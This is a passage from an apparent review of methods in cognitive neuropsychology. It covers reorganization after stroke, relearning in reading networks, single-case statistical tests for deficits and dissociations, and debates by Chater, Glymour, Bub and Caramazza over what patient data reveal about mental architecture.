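In other patients, activity on the undamaged side evidently helps. Several researchers have described people who partly recovered from a first stroke and then lost the recovered ability after a second stroke on the other side. One of them had pure alexia, and the patient's remaining ability to read worsened after damage to the matching part of the right hemisphere. This shows that the patient had been using the right hemisphere to read, but it does not show whether that hemisphere had always supported some reading or began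 to do so only after the first stroke.

Fischer-Baum and Campana expect methods that analyse the pattern of activity to be more informative than those that measure its strength. If a region represents spelling, *cough* and *dough* should produce similar patterns there, although they sound different. Such a result in a patient's right hemisphere would be evidence against a completely new process. To distinguish transfer from a backup route, researchers would also need to know whether the region represents spelling in healthy readers.

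The argument also limits what a normal-looking scan can show. JB's brain activity was normal during rhyme judgements, and Paulesu and colleagues concluded from this that "the subtraction logic works" for short-term memory of speech sounds. Their result makes it less likely that she had developed a new system. But if someone with a normal functional architecture can show unusual activity, then JB's normal activity does not prove that her architecture is normal. The better evidence for transparency in her case is that her performance fits theories of healthy memory.

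### Networks that relearn

Researchers can challenge transparency more directly with computer models, because they can observe everything that changes after the damage. Fischer-Baum and Campana cite two such studies among the criticisms of transparency. Welbourne and Lambon Ralph (2005) studied recovery after damage in a learning network that reads single words, and Welbourne and colleagues (2011) used functional reorganization to explain several types of acquired dyslexia.

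Relearning can produce a selective deficit after damage that was not selective. Suppose a network loses some connections at random and reads all words equally badly, and a researcher then resumes training. Regular words share their spelling-to-sound patterns with many other words, so practice on *mint* also helps with *hint*, but practice on other words does little for *yacht*. After a while the network may read regular words well and irregular words badly, which looks like surface dyslexia. A researcher who saw only the final scores might wrongly infer that the network had a separate route for irregular words and that the damage had hit it.

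It is hard to say whether this violates transparency. The network has no new units and learns in the same way as before, so one could describe it as the old system with weaker connections. But the strengths of the surviving connections have changed throughout the network, and the final errors reflect the relearning as much as the lesion. To derive the patient's performance, one would now need to know not only M + L but also how the patient had relearned, and for how long.

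Such a model shows that relearning could produce a selective problem with irregular words, but it doesn't show that this happens in patients. Researchers could test the idea by giving the same reading tests soon after a stroke and again during recovery. If the selective problem is present in the first days, relearning is unlikely to have produced it. If patients first have equal difficulty with all words and the problem becomes selective later, relearning is a serious possible explanation. Studies of patients who had strokes years earlier cannot distinguish these possibilities without early records.

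A reliable pattern of errors that appeared only during recovery would not by itself prove that a patient had developed a new process. It would be stronger evidence against transparency if no lesion to any model of healthy performance could produce the pattern, and if healthy people never showed it even when the task forced them to use a backup route. No one seems to have reported a pattern that meets all three conditions, but few researchers have looked for one in this way.

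### The defence from success

Coltheart reviewed the assumptions of fractionation, modularity, transparency and universality in *The assumptions of cognitive neuropsychology* (2017) and concluded that "all four remain defensible today". Mahon and Costa likewise say that the field's logic has not needed substantial revision in *Theoretical and methodological issues for twenty-first century cognitive neuropsychology*, their introduction to the same special issue of *Cognitive Neuropsychology*. The issue grew out of a workshop in honour of Caramazza, who had founded the journal with Coltheart, so its contributors were not a sceptical group.

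The assumptions are defensible in the sense that nobody has refuted them. Fractionation would be doubtful if evidence from healthy people showed that an ability had separate components, but no patient in a large and varied sample ever lost one without the others. The 64 stroke patients of Rice and colleagues did not show this pattern, since most of those with a deficit had trouble with only some categories. The weak form of modularity that Caramazza needs would fail if damage, practice or a change in the task never affected one part of an ability separately from the rest. Transparency is harder to defend because most of the evidence needed to test it is missing.

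Supporters therefore rely on the field's results, as Caramazza did when he called the justification pragmatic. In an early version of this defence, in 1991, Shallice compared findings from patients and healthy people in short-term memory, reading, writing, speech and visual perception, and argued that they agreed too well for individual differences and reorganization to be critical problems. Fischer-Baum and Campana add that if patients typically developed new processes, it would be hard to explain why other methods have so often supported conclusions drawn from patients.

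This is a good argument against the idea that transparency usually fails, but agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose other methods can show which of two architectures is correct, and that transparency holds in 60% of patients, who all point to the correct one. The other 40% point to either architecture at random, so half of them will point to the correct one by chance. Patients and other methods will then agree in 80% of cases, although transparency fails in 40%.

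The published record may exaggerate the agreement further. Researchers remember cases that changed a theory, and they can dismiss cases that fit no theory as examples of reorganization. Theories of healthy reading are also not fully independent of patient evidence, because researchers developed the two-route theory partly to explain patients' reading. A convincing test would list the conclusions researchers drew from patients before the other evidence was available, including those that turned out to be wrong.

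Success in one area also does not guarantee success in another. Paulesu and colleagues limit their conclusion about subtraction to short-term memory for speech sounds, and say that word meaning and the control of thought and action may work differently. In a talk abstract, *What is Cognitive Neuropsychology Good For?*, Caramazza values the field partly because it gives access to aspects of the mind that other approaches cannot easily reach. Patients would be most useful for studying these aspects, but there is little other evidence to check their results against, so the defence of the method by its success is weakest there.

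## How a deficit in one patient is established statistically

Every inference from a single patient starts with a claim about scores. HB's case, for example, could count against a theory of phonological dyslexia only if he really did badly on the sound tasks and read nonwords normally. Researchers judge this by comparing the patient's scores with those of control subjects, but they often have only ten or twenty controls, and a sample that small can be misleading.

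### One score against a small sample

The z-score is the simplest measure of how unusual a patient's score is. It is the number of standard deviations between the patient's score and the control mean. In a normal distribution, 2.3% of people fall more than two standard deviations below the mean, so a patient with a z-score of −2 seems to do worse than nearly 98% of healthy people.

That figure would be right if the researcher knew the mean and standard deviation of the whole healthy population, but a small sample gives only rough estimates of them. Rittmo and McIntosh explain in *The R package singcar* that variance estimates from small samples have a skewed distribution. These estimates are too low more often than too high, and dividing by a standard deviation that is too low makes the patient look more extreme.

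In 1998 John Crawford and David Howell popularized a better test in neuropsychology:

t = (x − m) / (s√((n + 1)/n)), with n − 1 degrees of freedom

Here x is the patient's score, m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the controls, and n is the number of controls. The test is an ordinary two-sample t-test in which one sample has a single member. The fraction (n + 1)/n equals 1 + 1/n, where the 1 accounts for variation between individuals and the 1/n for uncertainty about the control mean. The t distribution has thicker tails than the normal distribution, which allows for uncertainty about s. The one-tailed p-value also estimates the proportion of healthy people who would score lower than the patient.

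The table applies the test to a patient who scores exactly two control standard deviations below the control mean.

| Control subjects | t | Healthy people expected to score lower |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1.83 | 7.1% |
| 10 | −1.91 | 4.4% |
| 20 | −1.95 | 3.3% |
| 50 | −1.98 | 2.7% |

The z-score gives 2.3% in every row. With five controls, a researcher who uses z-scores and a 5% threshold will find a "deficit" in about 10% of healthy people.

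In *On comparing a single case with a control sample*, Crawford, Garthwaite and Howell (2009) defended the test against a rival that the psychologist Michael Corballis had proposed. They objected that his method did not account for uncertainty about the control mean, so it would produce too many false positives. They explained that their own method tests the hypothesis that the patient's score comes from the same population as the controls' scores. Rejecting that hypothesis does not show that brain damage caused the low score, since a few healthy people score just as low.

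### Impaired on one task, normal on another

Suppose 20 controls perform two tasks, X and Y. Their scores on each task have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and scores on the two tasks correlate at 0.6. A patient scores 30 on X and 45 on Y.

- On X, t = −20 / 10.25 = −1.95, and the one-tailed p is 0.03. The patient has a deficit.
- On Y, t = −5 / 10.25 = −0.49, and the one-tailed p is 0.32. The patient is within the normal range.

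One significant result and one non-significant result are not enough to establish a dissociation, because they do not show that the two results differ significantly. A patient who scored 33 on X and 32 on Y would be just inside the normal range on X and just outside it on Y, but a one-point difference is too small to support a theory.

The researcher therefore has to test the difference itself, by asking how often healthy people have such a large gap between the two tasks:

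t = ((x − mx) − (y − my)) / √((sx² + sy² − 2·r·sx·sy)(n + 1)/n), again with n − 1 degrees of freedom

The correlation between the controls' scores on the two tasks is r. In the example, the numerator is −20 − (−5) = −15 and the denominator is √(80 × 1.05) = 9.17, so t = −1.64 and the two-tailed p is 0.12. About 6% of healthy people would have a gap at least this large in the same direction, so the test does not establish a dissociation, although the patient does have a deficit on X.

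If the correlation between the two tasks were 0.8 instead of 0.6, the same scores would give t = −2.31 and p = 0.03, because healthy people's scores on the two tasks would rarely differ this much. Readers therefore need the correlation, as well as the controls' means and standard deviations, to check the claim.

The same problem appears in Rittmo and McIntosh's demonstration data, which come from a real patient, DF. Brain damage left her unable to recognize shapes by sight. In 2020, Hassan and colleagues tested her on the size-weight illusion, in which the smaller of two equally heavy objects feels heavier. They expected her illusion to be abnormally weak when she judged size by sight, and the difference between this condition and one in which she judged size by feel to be abnormally large. Compared with 28 controls, her illusion was abnormally weak by sight (t = −1.72, one-tailed p = 0.048)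 and within the normal range by feel. In Rittmo and McIntosh's analysis, however, the difference between the conditions was far from significant (p = 0.32).

### When the tasks use different scales

The formula above compares raw scores, so a point on X has to mean the same as a point on Y. This is reasonable for two conditions of one task, such as DF's, but not when X is the percentage of words read correctly and Y is a reaction time in milliseconds. In that case, researchers have to express each score in control standard deviations before subtracting.

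Each standard deviation is an estimate with its own error, so the difference between the two standardized scores no longer follows a t distribution. Crawford and Paul Garthwaite worked out an approximation, the revised standardized difference test. For the patient who scored 30 and 45, it gives t = 1.56 and p = 0.13, almost the same as the raw-score test.

The approximation becomes inaccurate for patients who are severely impaired on both tasks. If the estimated standard deviation is 10% too low, a patient who is one standard deviation below the mean appears to be about 1.1 below, but a patient who is eight below appears to be almost 8.9 below. If this error affects only one task, it can make the patient seem worse at that task than at the other when there is no real difference. According to Rittmo and McIntosh, the test starts to produce too many false positives when both scores are more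 than two standard deviations from the mean, and in one simulation with scores eight standard deviations away, the false positive rate reached 35%. They recommend a Bayesian version, which repeats the comparison with many plausible values for the control population's means, standard deviations and correlation.

### Criteria for a dissociation

Researchers had long debated what a dissociation implies for theories, but had paid much less attention to how to tell whether a patient has one. Crawford, Garthwaite and Gray, in *Wanted* (2003), proposed definitions that rest on significance tests:

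- **Deficit:** the patient scores significantly lower than the controls on the Crawford–Howell test.
- **Classical dissociation:** the patient has a deficit on X but not on Y, and the difference between X and Y is significant.
- **Strong dissociation:** the patient has deficits on both tasks, and the difference is significant.
- **Double dissociation:** two patients meet the criteria for a dissociation in opposite directions.

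*Evaluation of criteria for classical dissociations* (2005) used simulations to compare criteria that include a difference test with the conventional ones. The conventional criteria often found dissociations in healthy controls, and even more often in simulated patients with equal deficits on both tasks. If a patient's expected score is exactly at the cut-off on both tasks, and chance variation on the two is independent, the patient will pass one and fail the other half the time. The criteria with a difference test had low error rates for healthy controls and acceptable ones for the patients. The results for patients matter more, since researchers mostly test people who have some impairment.

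*Simple dissociations for a higher-powered neuropsychology* goes further and proposes that a dissociation logically requires only an abnormally large difference between a patient's scores on X and Y, whether or not either score counts as a deficit. Simulations showed that this rule detects more of the true dissociations.

The proposal is right that the classical criteria depend too much on which side of a cut-off a score falls, but it weakens the grounds for attributing a difference to the injury. With the 20 controls above, someone who scores 40 on X and 60 on Y has a significant difference (p = 0.04) but no deficit on either task. That person may have lost a lot of ability on X, or may always have been better at Y. Without earlier records, a deficit on X would give at least some reason to think that the injury is responsible.

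### Chance dissociations

All these error rates are for one patient and one pair of tasks. Bates, Appelbaum and Allard warned in *Statistical Constraints on the Use of Single Cases in Neuropsychological Research* (1991) that apparent dissociations will arise by chance when researchers screen many patients.

Testing more patients or more tasks produces more false dissociations. If 100 patients have no true dissociation, and each has a 2.5% chance of a significant difference in each direction, about five will seem to have a dissociation. There is about an 85% chance that these differences will include both directions, which makes a false double dissociation. Ten tasks make 45 pairs, so a researcher who tests every pair should expect about two false dissociations per patient.

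A double dissociation does not make chance a less likely explanation if the researcher picked the two patients from a large pool. *Quantifying dissociations in neuropsychological research* (2003) criticizes identifying double dissociations by subjective judgements of "high" and "low" scores, and introduces a way to calculate how likely one is to occur by chance, given the correlation between the measures.

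Researchers can also lower the significance threshold for each patient. *Frontotemporal lobar degeneration and social behaviour*, a study of 19 patients, required p < 0.0026 for each, which is 0.05 divided by 19. This works only if the researcher counts everyone who was tested.

### Why more controls do not help much

The tests already miss many real deficits, and stricter thresholds make them miss more. McIntosh, in *The problem of power in single-case neuropsychology*, observes that researchers have focused much more on false positives than on statistical power, the probability of detecting an effect that exists.

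Rittmo and McIntosh calculate the power to detect a deficit of two standard deviations, such as a score of 70 on a test with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. With 16 controls and a one-tailed test at 5%, the power is 58%. Beyond 15 controls, each extra one adds less than half a percentage point of power. Even with unlimited controls, the power would be only about 64%.

In a group study, power keeps rising with the number of subjects because the averages become more precise. Adding controls to a single-case study raises power only up to a limit, because there is still only one patient. As the number of controls grows, the denominator of the Crawford–Howell test shrinks towards s, the controls' standard deviation. Even with unlimited controls, the deficit would have to be about 2.5 standard deviations for 80% power. Someone who was well above average before a stroke can lose two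 standard deviations and still score in the normal range, and testing more controls would not show what that person's score used to be.

Tests for dissociations are no more powerful. In another of Rittmo and McIntosh's examples, the patient is expected to score two standard deviations below the mean on one task and half a standard deviation above it on the other. With 15 controls and a correlation of 0.5 between the tasks, the standardized difference test detects this large gap 60% of the time. With unlimited controls, it would detect the gap about 71% of the time, but only about 30% of the time at the threshold of 0.0026.

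Low power also weakens the claim of normal performance in "impaired on X, normal on Y". If a lesion lowers performance on Y by two standard deviations and there are 16 controls, about four in ten patients will still test as normal on Y. A non-significant result on Y is therefore weak evidence that the ability is intact, just as a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two abilities are impaired together. The patient who scored 30 and 45 is an unclear case. The method works best with clear cases such as WB, who read familiar words well but hardly any nonwords.

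Researchers can gain some statistical power by testing the patient again. *Maximising the power of comparing single cases* (2007) extends the Crawford–Howell test to repeated testing and shows the gain in simulations. Retesting averages out day-to-day variation in the patient's performance, but it cannot measure the patient's ability before the injury. Statistical adjustment for age or education helps estimate this by comparing the patient with the performance expected of a similar healthy person.

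A newer approach fits one statistical model to the whole experiment. *Bayesian Multilevel Single Case Models using ‘Stan’* reports that this approach was "ten times more reliable" than Crawford's test in simulations. The simulations covered only one case without a dissociation and one with a simple dissociation, and the claim comes from the method's developers, so it needs independent checking.

### What good practice now requires

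Controls sometimes need to match the patient on more than age and years of schooling. In *Single case-control design for the study of the neuropsychological deficits and dissociations*, Ferreira-Correia, Anderson and colleagues (2020) studied South Africans with a rare inherited disease similar to Huntington's. Test norms from other countries would have made many healthy South Africans look impaired, so the researchers also matched controls to patients on ethnicity and type of school, and required at least 20 controls.

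Ferreira-Correia and colleagues checked how the control scores were distributed, because the Crawford–Howell test assumes a normal distribution. Scores on easy tasks violate this assumption. If healthy readers average 99% with a standard deviation of one point, a patient who scores 96% gets t = −2.93 and seems severely impaired after a few errors. They dropped the tests with the most skewed scores and those on which every control had the same score. Using a harder version of the task is a better solution if the patient can manage it.

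Rittmo and McIntosh consider a dissociation convincing when several tasks that measure the same ability give consistent results on more than one occasion. For a patient found by screening, the later occasions should use new items, and the researcher should not count the screening scores as confirmation.

A report should give the effect size and its uncertainty as well as the p-value, as *Point and interval estimates of effect sizes for the case-controls design* (Crawford, Garthwaite and Porter, 2010) recommends. Saying only that DF's result is significant at the 5% level would not show how uncertain the estimate is. The best estimate is that 4.8% of healthy people would have a weaker visual illusion than hers, but the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 12%.

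Researchers can also preregister a study by filing a dated plan of their hypotheses and analyses before they see the data. Binney, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Practical routes to preregistration*, looked at the strictest form, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the result. Only one of the 62 such papers that *Cortex* accepted from 2018 to 2022 involved patients, compared with nearly half of its ordinary research articles in 2022.

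Single-patient studies are hard to plan in advance because researchers often design each experiment in response to how the patient did on the last one. They can still explore freely at first, then write down which difference they expect and which statistical test they will use before giving the patient new items.

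## What dissociations and associations imply

Even if every statistical test confirms a patient's pattern of scores, for example that WB could read familiar words but not nonwords, researchers still have to decide what the pattern implies about the functional architecture. They disagree about how much weight each kind of pattern deserves.

### Difficulty and the single dissociation

*Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes* (Chater and Ganis, 1991) uses walking and running to show how difficulty alone can produce a single dissociation. Many people can walk normally but hardly run at all. Running uses the same legs and lungs as walking but demands more of them. Similarly, a mental component working at half its capacity might be good enough for one task but not for a harder one. Neuropsychologists call the resulting dissociation a resource artefact.

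Coltheart and Shallice gave double dissociations more weight than single ones because a single dissociation may only mean that one task is harder than the other. For example, some people can walk but not run, while presumably nobody can run but not walk. If damage to a shared component is severe enough to stop the easier task, it should stop the harder one too.

Caramazza, by contrast, held that the second, reversed dissociation has no special status, and that its value as evidence depends on which models researchers are comparing. The case of KF supports this view. KF learned normally despite a very poor short-term memory, and this was by itself evidence against the modal model of memory. People with amnesia show the reverse pattern, which completes a double dissociation, but they do not strengthen the case against the model because it already allowed for amnesia.

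For other models, the reversed dissociation is decisive. A theory with only one reading route could explain WB's results if nonwords were simply harder to read than words, but it could not then explain MP's opposite results. WB's results alone are a problem for some models. In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003), Nick Chater notes that phonological dyslexia is a challenge for some types of learning network, and he argues that a single dissociation can be strong evidence if a whole class of models cannot reproduce it.

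### Two patients and one resource

Two patients can also show opposite dissociations when there is only one component to damage. Suppose tasks A and B both depend on a single resource, r, such as the capacity of one memory store. It is 1 in healthy people and 0 if damage has destroyed the store. The proportion of correct answers on each task is:

A = r

B = 3r² − 2r³

Both scores rise from 0 to 1 as r increases, but B rises slowly at first, then faster than A, then slowly again.

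| | r | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First patient | 0.3 | 30% | 22% |
| Second patient | 0.7 | 70% | 78% |

The first patient is better at A and the second is better at B. A researcher who looked at each patient separately might see a double dissociation and infer that A and B depend on different components.

Comparing the patients on each task reveals the mistake. The second patient does better on both, because both scores rise with r. *Discovery Problem and Cognitive Neuropsychology* quotes Shallice's stricter criterion from 1988, under which one patient must do significantly better than the other on the first task and significantly worse on the second. No two patients who differ only in r, including these two, can meet this criterion.

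The gaps in the table are only eight percentage points, but a steeper curve would make them larger. If the score on B jumped from 0% to 100% at r = 0.5, the first patient would score 30% on A and 0% on B, while the second would score 70% on A and 100% on B.

Two opposite dissociations cannot come from a single resource if each patient is normal on one task and impaired on the other. The patient who is normal on task A does better on A than the other patient, and the reverse is true of task B, so the scores must cross. If one or both patients are impaired on both tasks, the scores may not cross. Two strong dissociations in opposite directions can therefore meet the statistical criteria of Crawford and colleagues and still come from a single resource.

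### Reversed association

Shallice's criterion assumes that performance on both tasks improves as the resource increases. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, wanted a test that needed fewer assumptions, because a single process can produce both single and double dissociations. For example, a cautious patient will score higher than a hasty one on a test of accuracy but lower on a test of how many items a person finishes in a minute, even though the two patients differ only in how cautious they are.

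Dunn and Kirsner's test is the reversed association, which they define as any nonmonotonic relation between two tasks. In other words, scores on one task neither always rise nor always fall as scores on the other rise. Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, state it as two findings that must both be present:

- In one comparison, whoever does better on task A also does better on task B.
- In another comparison, whoever does better on A does worse on B.

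The comparisons can be between patients or between experimental conditions. The two patients in the table show the first finding. A third patient who scored 60% on A and 90% on B would show the second finding, having done worse than the second patient on A and better on B. No single process could produce all three pairs of scores if more of it always helps a given task or always hurts it.

How much evidence researchers need therefore depends on what they assume. Kadlec and van Rooij point out that if performance on both tasks improves with the process, a crossing between two patients is enough to rule out a single process. If performance on one task might get worse, as speed can with greater caution, researchers need the full reversed association.

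Kadlec and van Rooij also showed that a reversed association can occur without functionally independent processes, contrary to Dunn and Kirsner's claim. Processes are functionally independent when the strength of one does not determine the strength of the other. In the counterexample, performance on one task is p₁ + p₂, but the second process weakens as the first gets stronger, so that p₂ = −p₁². Performance is then p₁ − p₁², which rises until p₁ = 0.5 and then falls. If performance on another task simply improves with p₁, the two tasks will show a reversed association even though one process completely determines the other. A similar trade-off might occur in the brain, since Fischer-Baum and Campana suggested that reading may recover at the expense of face recognition when both compete for the same tissue.

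### Two components that serve both tasks

A properly crossed double dissociation shows that the patients differ in more than one respect, but not that the two tasks use separate systems. Chater imagines two tasks that depend on the same components except for one tiny part specific to each. Damage to either part can produce an arbitrarily extreme dissociation. Similarly, one person may be allergic to prawns but not peanuts, and another to peanuts but not prawns, yet people don't have a separate digestive system for each food. In Chater's example, a researcher would still be right to infer that each task needs something the other does not.

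Even that weaker conclusion can be wrong. *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology* (Glymour, 1994) describes a system that names shapes by passing information through two modules in sequence. The first module handles rectangles more easily than ovals, and the second handles ovals more easily than rectangles. Slight damage to the first module stops the system from naming ovals, and slight damage to the second stops it from naming rectangles. The two damaged systems show a double dissociation that meets Shallice's criterion, even though naming either shape requires both modules.

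Glymour uses the example against Shallice, who had claimed that a double dissociation shows that at least one of the tasks uses a module that the other does not. The researcher can infer that there are two modules, but not that either task can be done without one of them.

In Chater's most awkward example, the two tasks depend on each component to the same degree. People normally stand up to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit, and do both with their dominant hand. Someone who injures that hand can no longer write but can pick fruit with the other. Someone who injures both legs can write on the board from a chair but can hardly pick fruit. The tasks doubly dissociate, although healthy people use the same legs and the same hand for both, because each task has a backup strategy for the loss of a different part.

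The researcher in this example would be wrong about how healthy people do the tasks, but there is a real difference between the tasks, since the left hand can pick fruit but cannot write. A model of the normal system should include backup routes, and if it does, the double dissociation is evidence about those routes. Researchers can also look for the backup by measuring whether the spared task has become slower, or by changing the task so that the backup doesn't help, for example by asking the person to pick fruit that needs two hands.

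Chater concludes that double dissociation is not a reliable general principle for uncovering cognitive structure and that researchers must judge each case on its merits. Davies thinks this does not harm cognitive neuropsychology, because the field never really relied on a special rule of inference from double dissociations. On this view, the argument from MP and WB was always that the two-route theory explained their errors better than its rivals did. Davies's account describes the best studies well, but some researchers have written as if such a rule existed. The abstract of *Methods of Association and Dissociation for Establishing Selective Brain-Behavior Relations* calls the double dissociation model "a gold standard", though for linking processes to parts of the brain.

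### Associations and the same three patterns

Associations have their own weakness, because a patient can fail two tasks that share no component. Suppose that in one theory, task A needs components x and y, while task B needs x and z. In a rival theory, A needs only p and B needs only q. Both theories allow a patient to fail A alone, B alone, or both.

| Pattern | Tasks share x | Tasks share nothing |
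|---|---|---|
| Only A fails | y damaged | p damaged |
| Only B fails | z damaged | q damaged |
| Both fail | x damaged, or both y and z | Both p and q damaged |

A patient who fails tasks A and B seems to support the theory that both require a shared component, x. But someone who thinks the tasks use separate components can always say that the patient has two functional lesions. If a patient has lost x but still performs A normally, this dissociation contradicts the shared-component theory, and no further damage can explain why A is normal. This is why neuropsychologists have usually trusted dissociations more than associations.

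Symptoms that occur together may not share a cognitive cause, as Gerstmann syndrome shows. Patients with this syndrome have trouble with calculation and with telling left from right, among other things. *Discovery Problem and Cognitive Neuropsychology* recounts how psychologists speculated about what the symptoms had in common until they found that each could occur without the others. The symptoms occurred together because the brain areas responsible are close together.

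How often each pattern occurs is more informative than which patterns are possible. Suppose damage affects x, y and z independently, each in 10% of patients. Then 19% will fail task A, 19% will fail task B, and about 11% will fail both. If the tasks instead share nothing and damage affects p and q independently, each in 19% of patients, only 3.6% will fail both. In a thousand unselected patients, a researcher could easily distinguish 109 double failures from 36, but a single patient can't show how common double failures are.

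However, strokes don't damage components independently. If p and q depend on neighbouring tissue, the rival theory can also predict 109 or more double failures. Randi Starrfelt and her co-authors argue that large, unbiased samples can in principle distinguish a shared mechanism from separate processes that the same disorder often affects. Associations could then serve as evidence, but researchers would have to recruit patients without regard to their deficits, as Rice and colleagues did with their 64 stroke patients.

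A third task could also test the theory of a shared component, if it needs x and nothing else. The theory implies that everyone who fails this task will also fail A and B. One patient who failed it but passed A would refute the theory, just as HB counted against the theory that a general problem with speech sounds causes phonological dyslexia.

### What Glymour proved

Glymour thought that researchers were asking the wrong question when they debated whether dissociations were better evidence than associations. He asked instead which architectures *any* method could tell apart, given all the patients one could wish for. To make the question precise, he treated an architecture as a graph, with components as points and connections as arrows, and made several simplifying assumptions:

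- Universality and transparency hold, so a patient's graph is the normal one with some points or arrows missing.
- Each ability is either normal or lost.
- Information never loops back to a component it has already passed through.
- If several paths normally serve an ability, losing any of them destroys it.
- Every possible combination of damage eventually turns up in some patient.

In one of Glymour's examples, two inputs and two outputs give four abilities. If the inputs are seen and heard words and the outputs are speech and writing, the abilities are reading aloud, copying, repeating, and writing to dictation. Glymour compares six architectures. In one, each ability has its own path, so patients can lose any combination, which makes 15 patterns of loss. In another, all four abilities pass through one central component, and only nine patterns are possible. A patient with this architecture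 who can copy and repeat must also be able to read aloud, because copying requires seen words to reach the centre and repeating requires the centre to reach speech.

In each of the other four architectures, a patient can lose one particular ability on its own. Each of these architectures allows those nine patterns and one more.

A researcher will eventually find the right architecture among these six by always picking the one that allows every pattern seen so far and as few others as possible. If no patient has ever lost exactly one ability, this is the architecture with the central component. If a patient is then found who cannot read aloud but can do everything else, the researcher switches to the architecture that allows this. A second patient, who has lost only copying, would leave only the architecture with four separate paths. Once the researcher reaches the right architecture, they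 will never need to change it, but they usually won't know they have reached it, since the next patient might show something new.

The method fails if the list also includes a seventh architecture that replaces one original component with two in sequence, so that everything passing through one also passes through the other. Destroying either has the same effect as destroying the original. More generally, Glymour shows that a network can replace any component without changing the possible patterns, as long as every input to the network can reach every output. The number of such alternatives grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

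Under these assumptions, patients can reveal a good deal about the architecture, but not whether one component is several that always work together. Glymour concludes that Caramazza was essentially right about dissociations. The important evidence is which combinations of spared and lost abilities occur, whatever researchers call them.

The result holds only if damage is all-or-none. If damage can be partial, and reading aloud requires more of the central component than the other three abilities do, then slight damage to that component will remove only reading aloud. That is the same pattern that led the researcher to reject the central component. Since any of the four abilities might require the most, researchers cannot tell even these six simple architectures apart. Glymour calls identifying modules from deficits "hopeless" on these assumptions, unless researchers have strong independent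 evidence about how much each ability requires of each component.

Most brain damage is partial, so this is a serious problem. But Glymour considers only which abilities a patient has lost, and real scores contain more information than that. Healthy people can also provide some evidence about how much each task needs from a shared component. If reading aloud needs the most, healthy people who are working very fast or doing something else at the same time might have trouble with reading aloud first. This evidence would not be conclusive, because time pressure may also affect other components.

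His assumption that every combination of damage will eventually turn up is much too generous. Strokes damage the areas supplied by particular arteries, so some combinations may never occur. Without this assumption, even the problem with six architectures may have no solution, because a missing pattern could mean either that the architecture rules it out or that no stroke causes it.

### Bub and Bub's alternative

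In 1988 the philosopher Jeffrey Bub and the neuropsychologist Daniel Bub, one of the researchers who had reported MP, criticized Caramazza's argument against group studies. They thought it relied on a hypothetico-deductive picture of science, in which data support a theory if they follow from it. They proposed Glymour's bootstrapping instead, in which researchers use some results to infer the functional lesion and others to test the theory. In the research project listed on Grantome, Jeffrey Bub tried to work out this approach in detail.

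Glymour's disagreement with Caramazza may have been smaller than it looked. Glymour reports in a footnote that Caramazza told him he also regarded inference in cognitive neuropsychology as bootstrapping and had meant this in his articles.

Bootstrapping answers the charge of circularity, but it can't distinguish between two architectures that allow exactly the same patterns. Bub and Bub suggested in 1991 that researchers could identify the whole architecture if each component had a task specific to it. Glymour agrees that this seems correct, but calls it extraordinarily optimistic. Finding such a task is realistic for some components. For example, asking a patient to name single letters tests letter recognition without the store of spellings. It is hard to think of such a task for a component that lies between several others.

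*Discovery Problem and Cognitive Neuropsychology* sets out two further assumptions that Jeffrey Bub made in his 1994 answer to Glymour. The first is that splitting one component into several that always work together doesn't make a new theory, because it only describes that component's inner parts. The second is that each component has a single quantity that damage reduces, and that performance on every task using the component worsens as the quantity falls, though at different rates. Together they exclude Glymour's example of ovals and rectangles. Under the first assumption, the two modules in sequence count as one component. Under the second, no single quantity could explain why some patients can name only ovals and others only rectangles.

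*Discovery Problem and Cognitive Neuropsychology* objects that these assumptions would ruin the diagrams researchers draw. When it applies an extended version of the first assumption to a published diagram of how people read and repeat words, only three components remain. One of them combines visual analysis, the store of spellings and the conversion of letters to sounds. Partial damage to this component would affect different tasks depending on which part was damaged, which contradicts the second assumption. The objection is weaker against Bub, who allowed an extra component if a dissociation could reveal it. But it shows that a theorist may have to give up a lot to guarantee a unique answer.

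### Kosslyn, Caramazza and patient NG

Stephen Kosslyn and Michael Van Kleeck argued in 1990 that it is virtually impossible to arrive at a correct theory just by observing patterns of deficits. *Is Cognitive Neuropsychology Possible?* (Caramazza, 1992) answered them, and Kosslyn and Intriligator replied in the same issue of the journal. Kosslyn and Intriligator accept what they call "weak" cognitive neuropsychology, which uses patients only to constrain theories. They compare the "strong" version, which uses patients to infer the structure of the normal system, to sitting on a one-legged stool, and argue that it also needs facts about the brain and explicit computational models.

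Caramazza's main example was NG, a woman with damage to the left side of the brain who made errors at the ends of words. Her errors were on the right when words were printed normally, on the left when they were mirror-reversed, and at the bottom when they were vertical. She also missed the last letters of words that someone spelled aloud to her, and made errors at the ends of words when she wrote or spelled them herself. Caramazza concluded that one level of representation records the identity and order of a word's letters regardless of how they appear on the page, and that NG had damage to the right half of this representation.

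Kosslyn and Intriligator offer several other explanations. In one, NG underestimates how far she must scan to reach the end of a word. They suggest that she also had trouble with words she heard or spelled aloud because she pictured them and then scanned the picture. They point out that her damage included the left parietal lobe, which helps direct attention and judge distances.

Caramazza's explanation is simpler than Kosslyn and Intriligator's, which has to assume that NG pictured even easy words. But NG also neglected the right half of some kinds of objects, and damage to a representation of letters would not explain this. Kosslyn and Intriligator suggest testing whether she took longer to read words with widely spaced letters, which would support the scanning explanation. They also wanted to know how long she took to say or write each letter of a word. Both are good suggestions, but they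 are behavioural tests that a cognitive neuropsychologist could carry out without knowing where the damage was.

As Kosslyn and Intriligator quote him, Caramazza thought that behavioural observations of patients "can stand on their own", and that theories of mental processes can develop independently of anatomy. He argued that if theories had to match the brain in detail to be interesting, most research on language would be of little interest, because so little was known about how the brain carries out language. He also denied that more explicit theories would solve the problem of reorganization.

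Caramazza was right that a theory of reading can be developed without first having a theory of neurons. He also accepted that anatomy and physiology are fundamental to any theory of the brain's functional organization. But Glymour's results make the strong version of cognitive theory's independence from neuroscience hard to defend if patients' deficits are the only evidence, since the same deficits can fit many architectures.

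Evidence from the brain has similar problems. Chater notes that two tasks may activate different places in a brain scan only because they use shared components to different degrees. Computational models help more directly with the question Glymour left open about what each task demands of each component, because the modeller has to specify those demands. The modeller can then damage the model and see which dissociations follow.

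## Damage to systems whose workings are known

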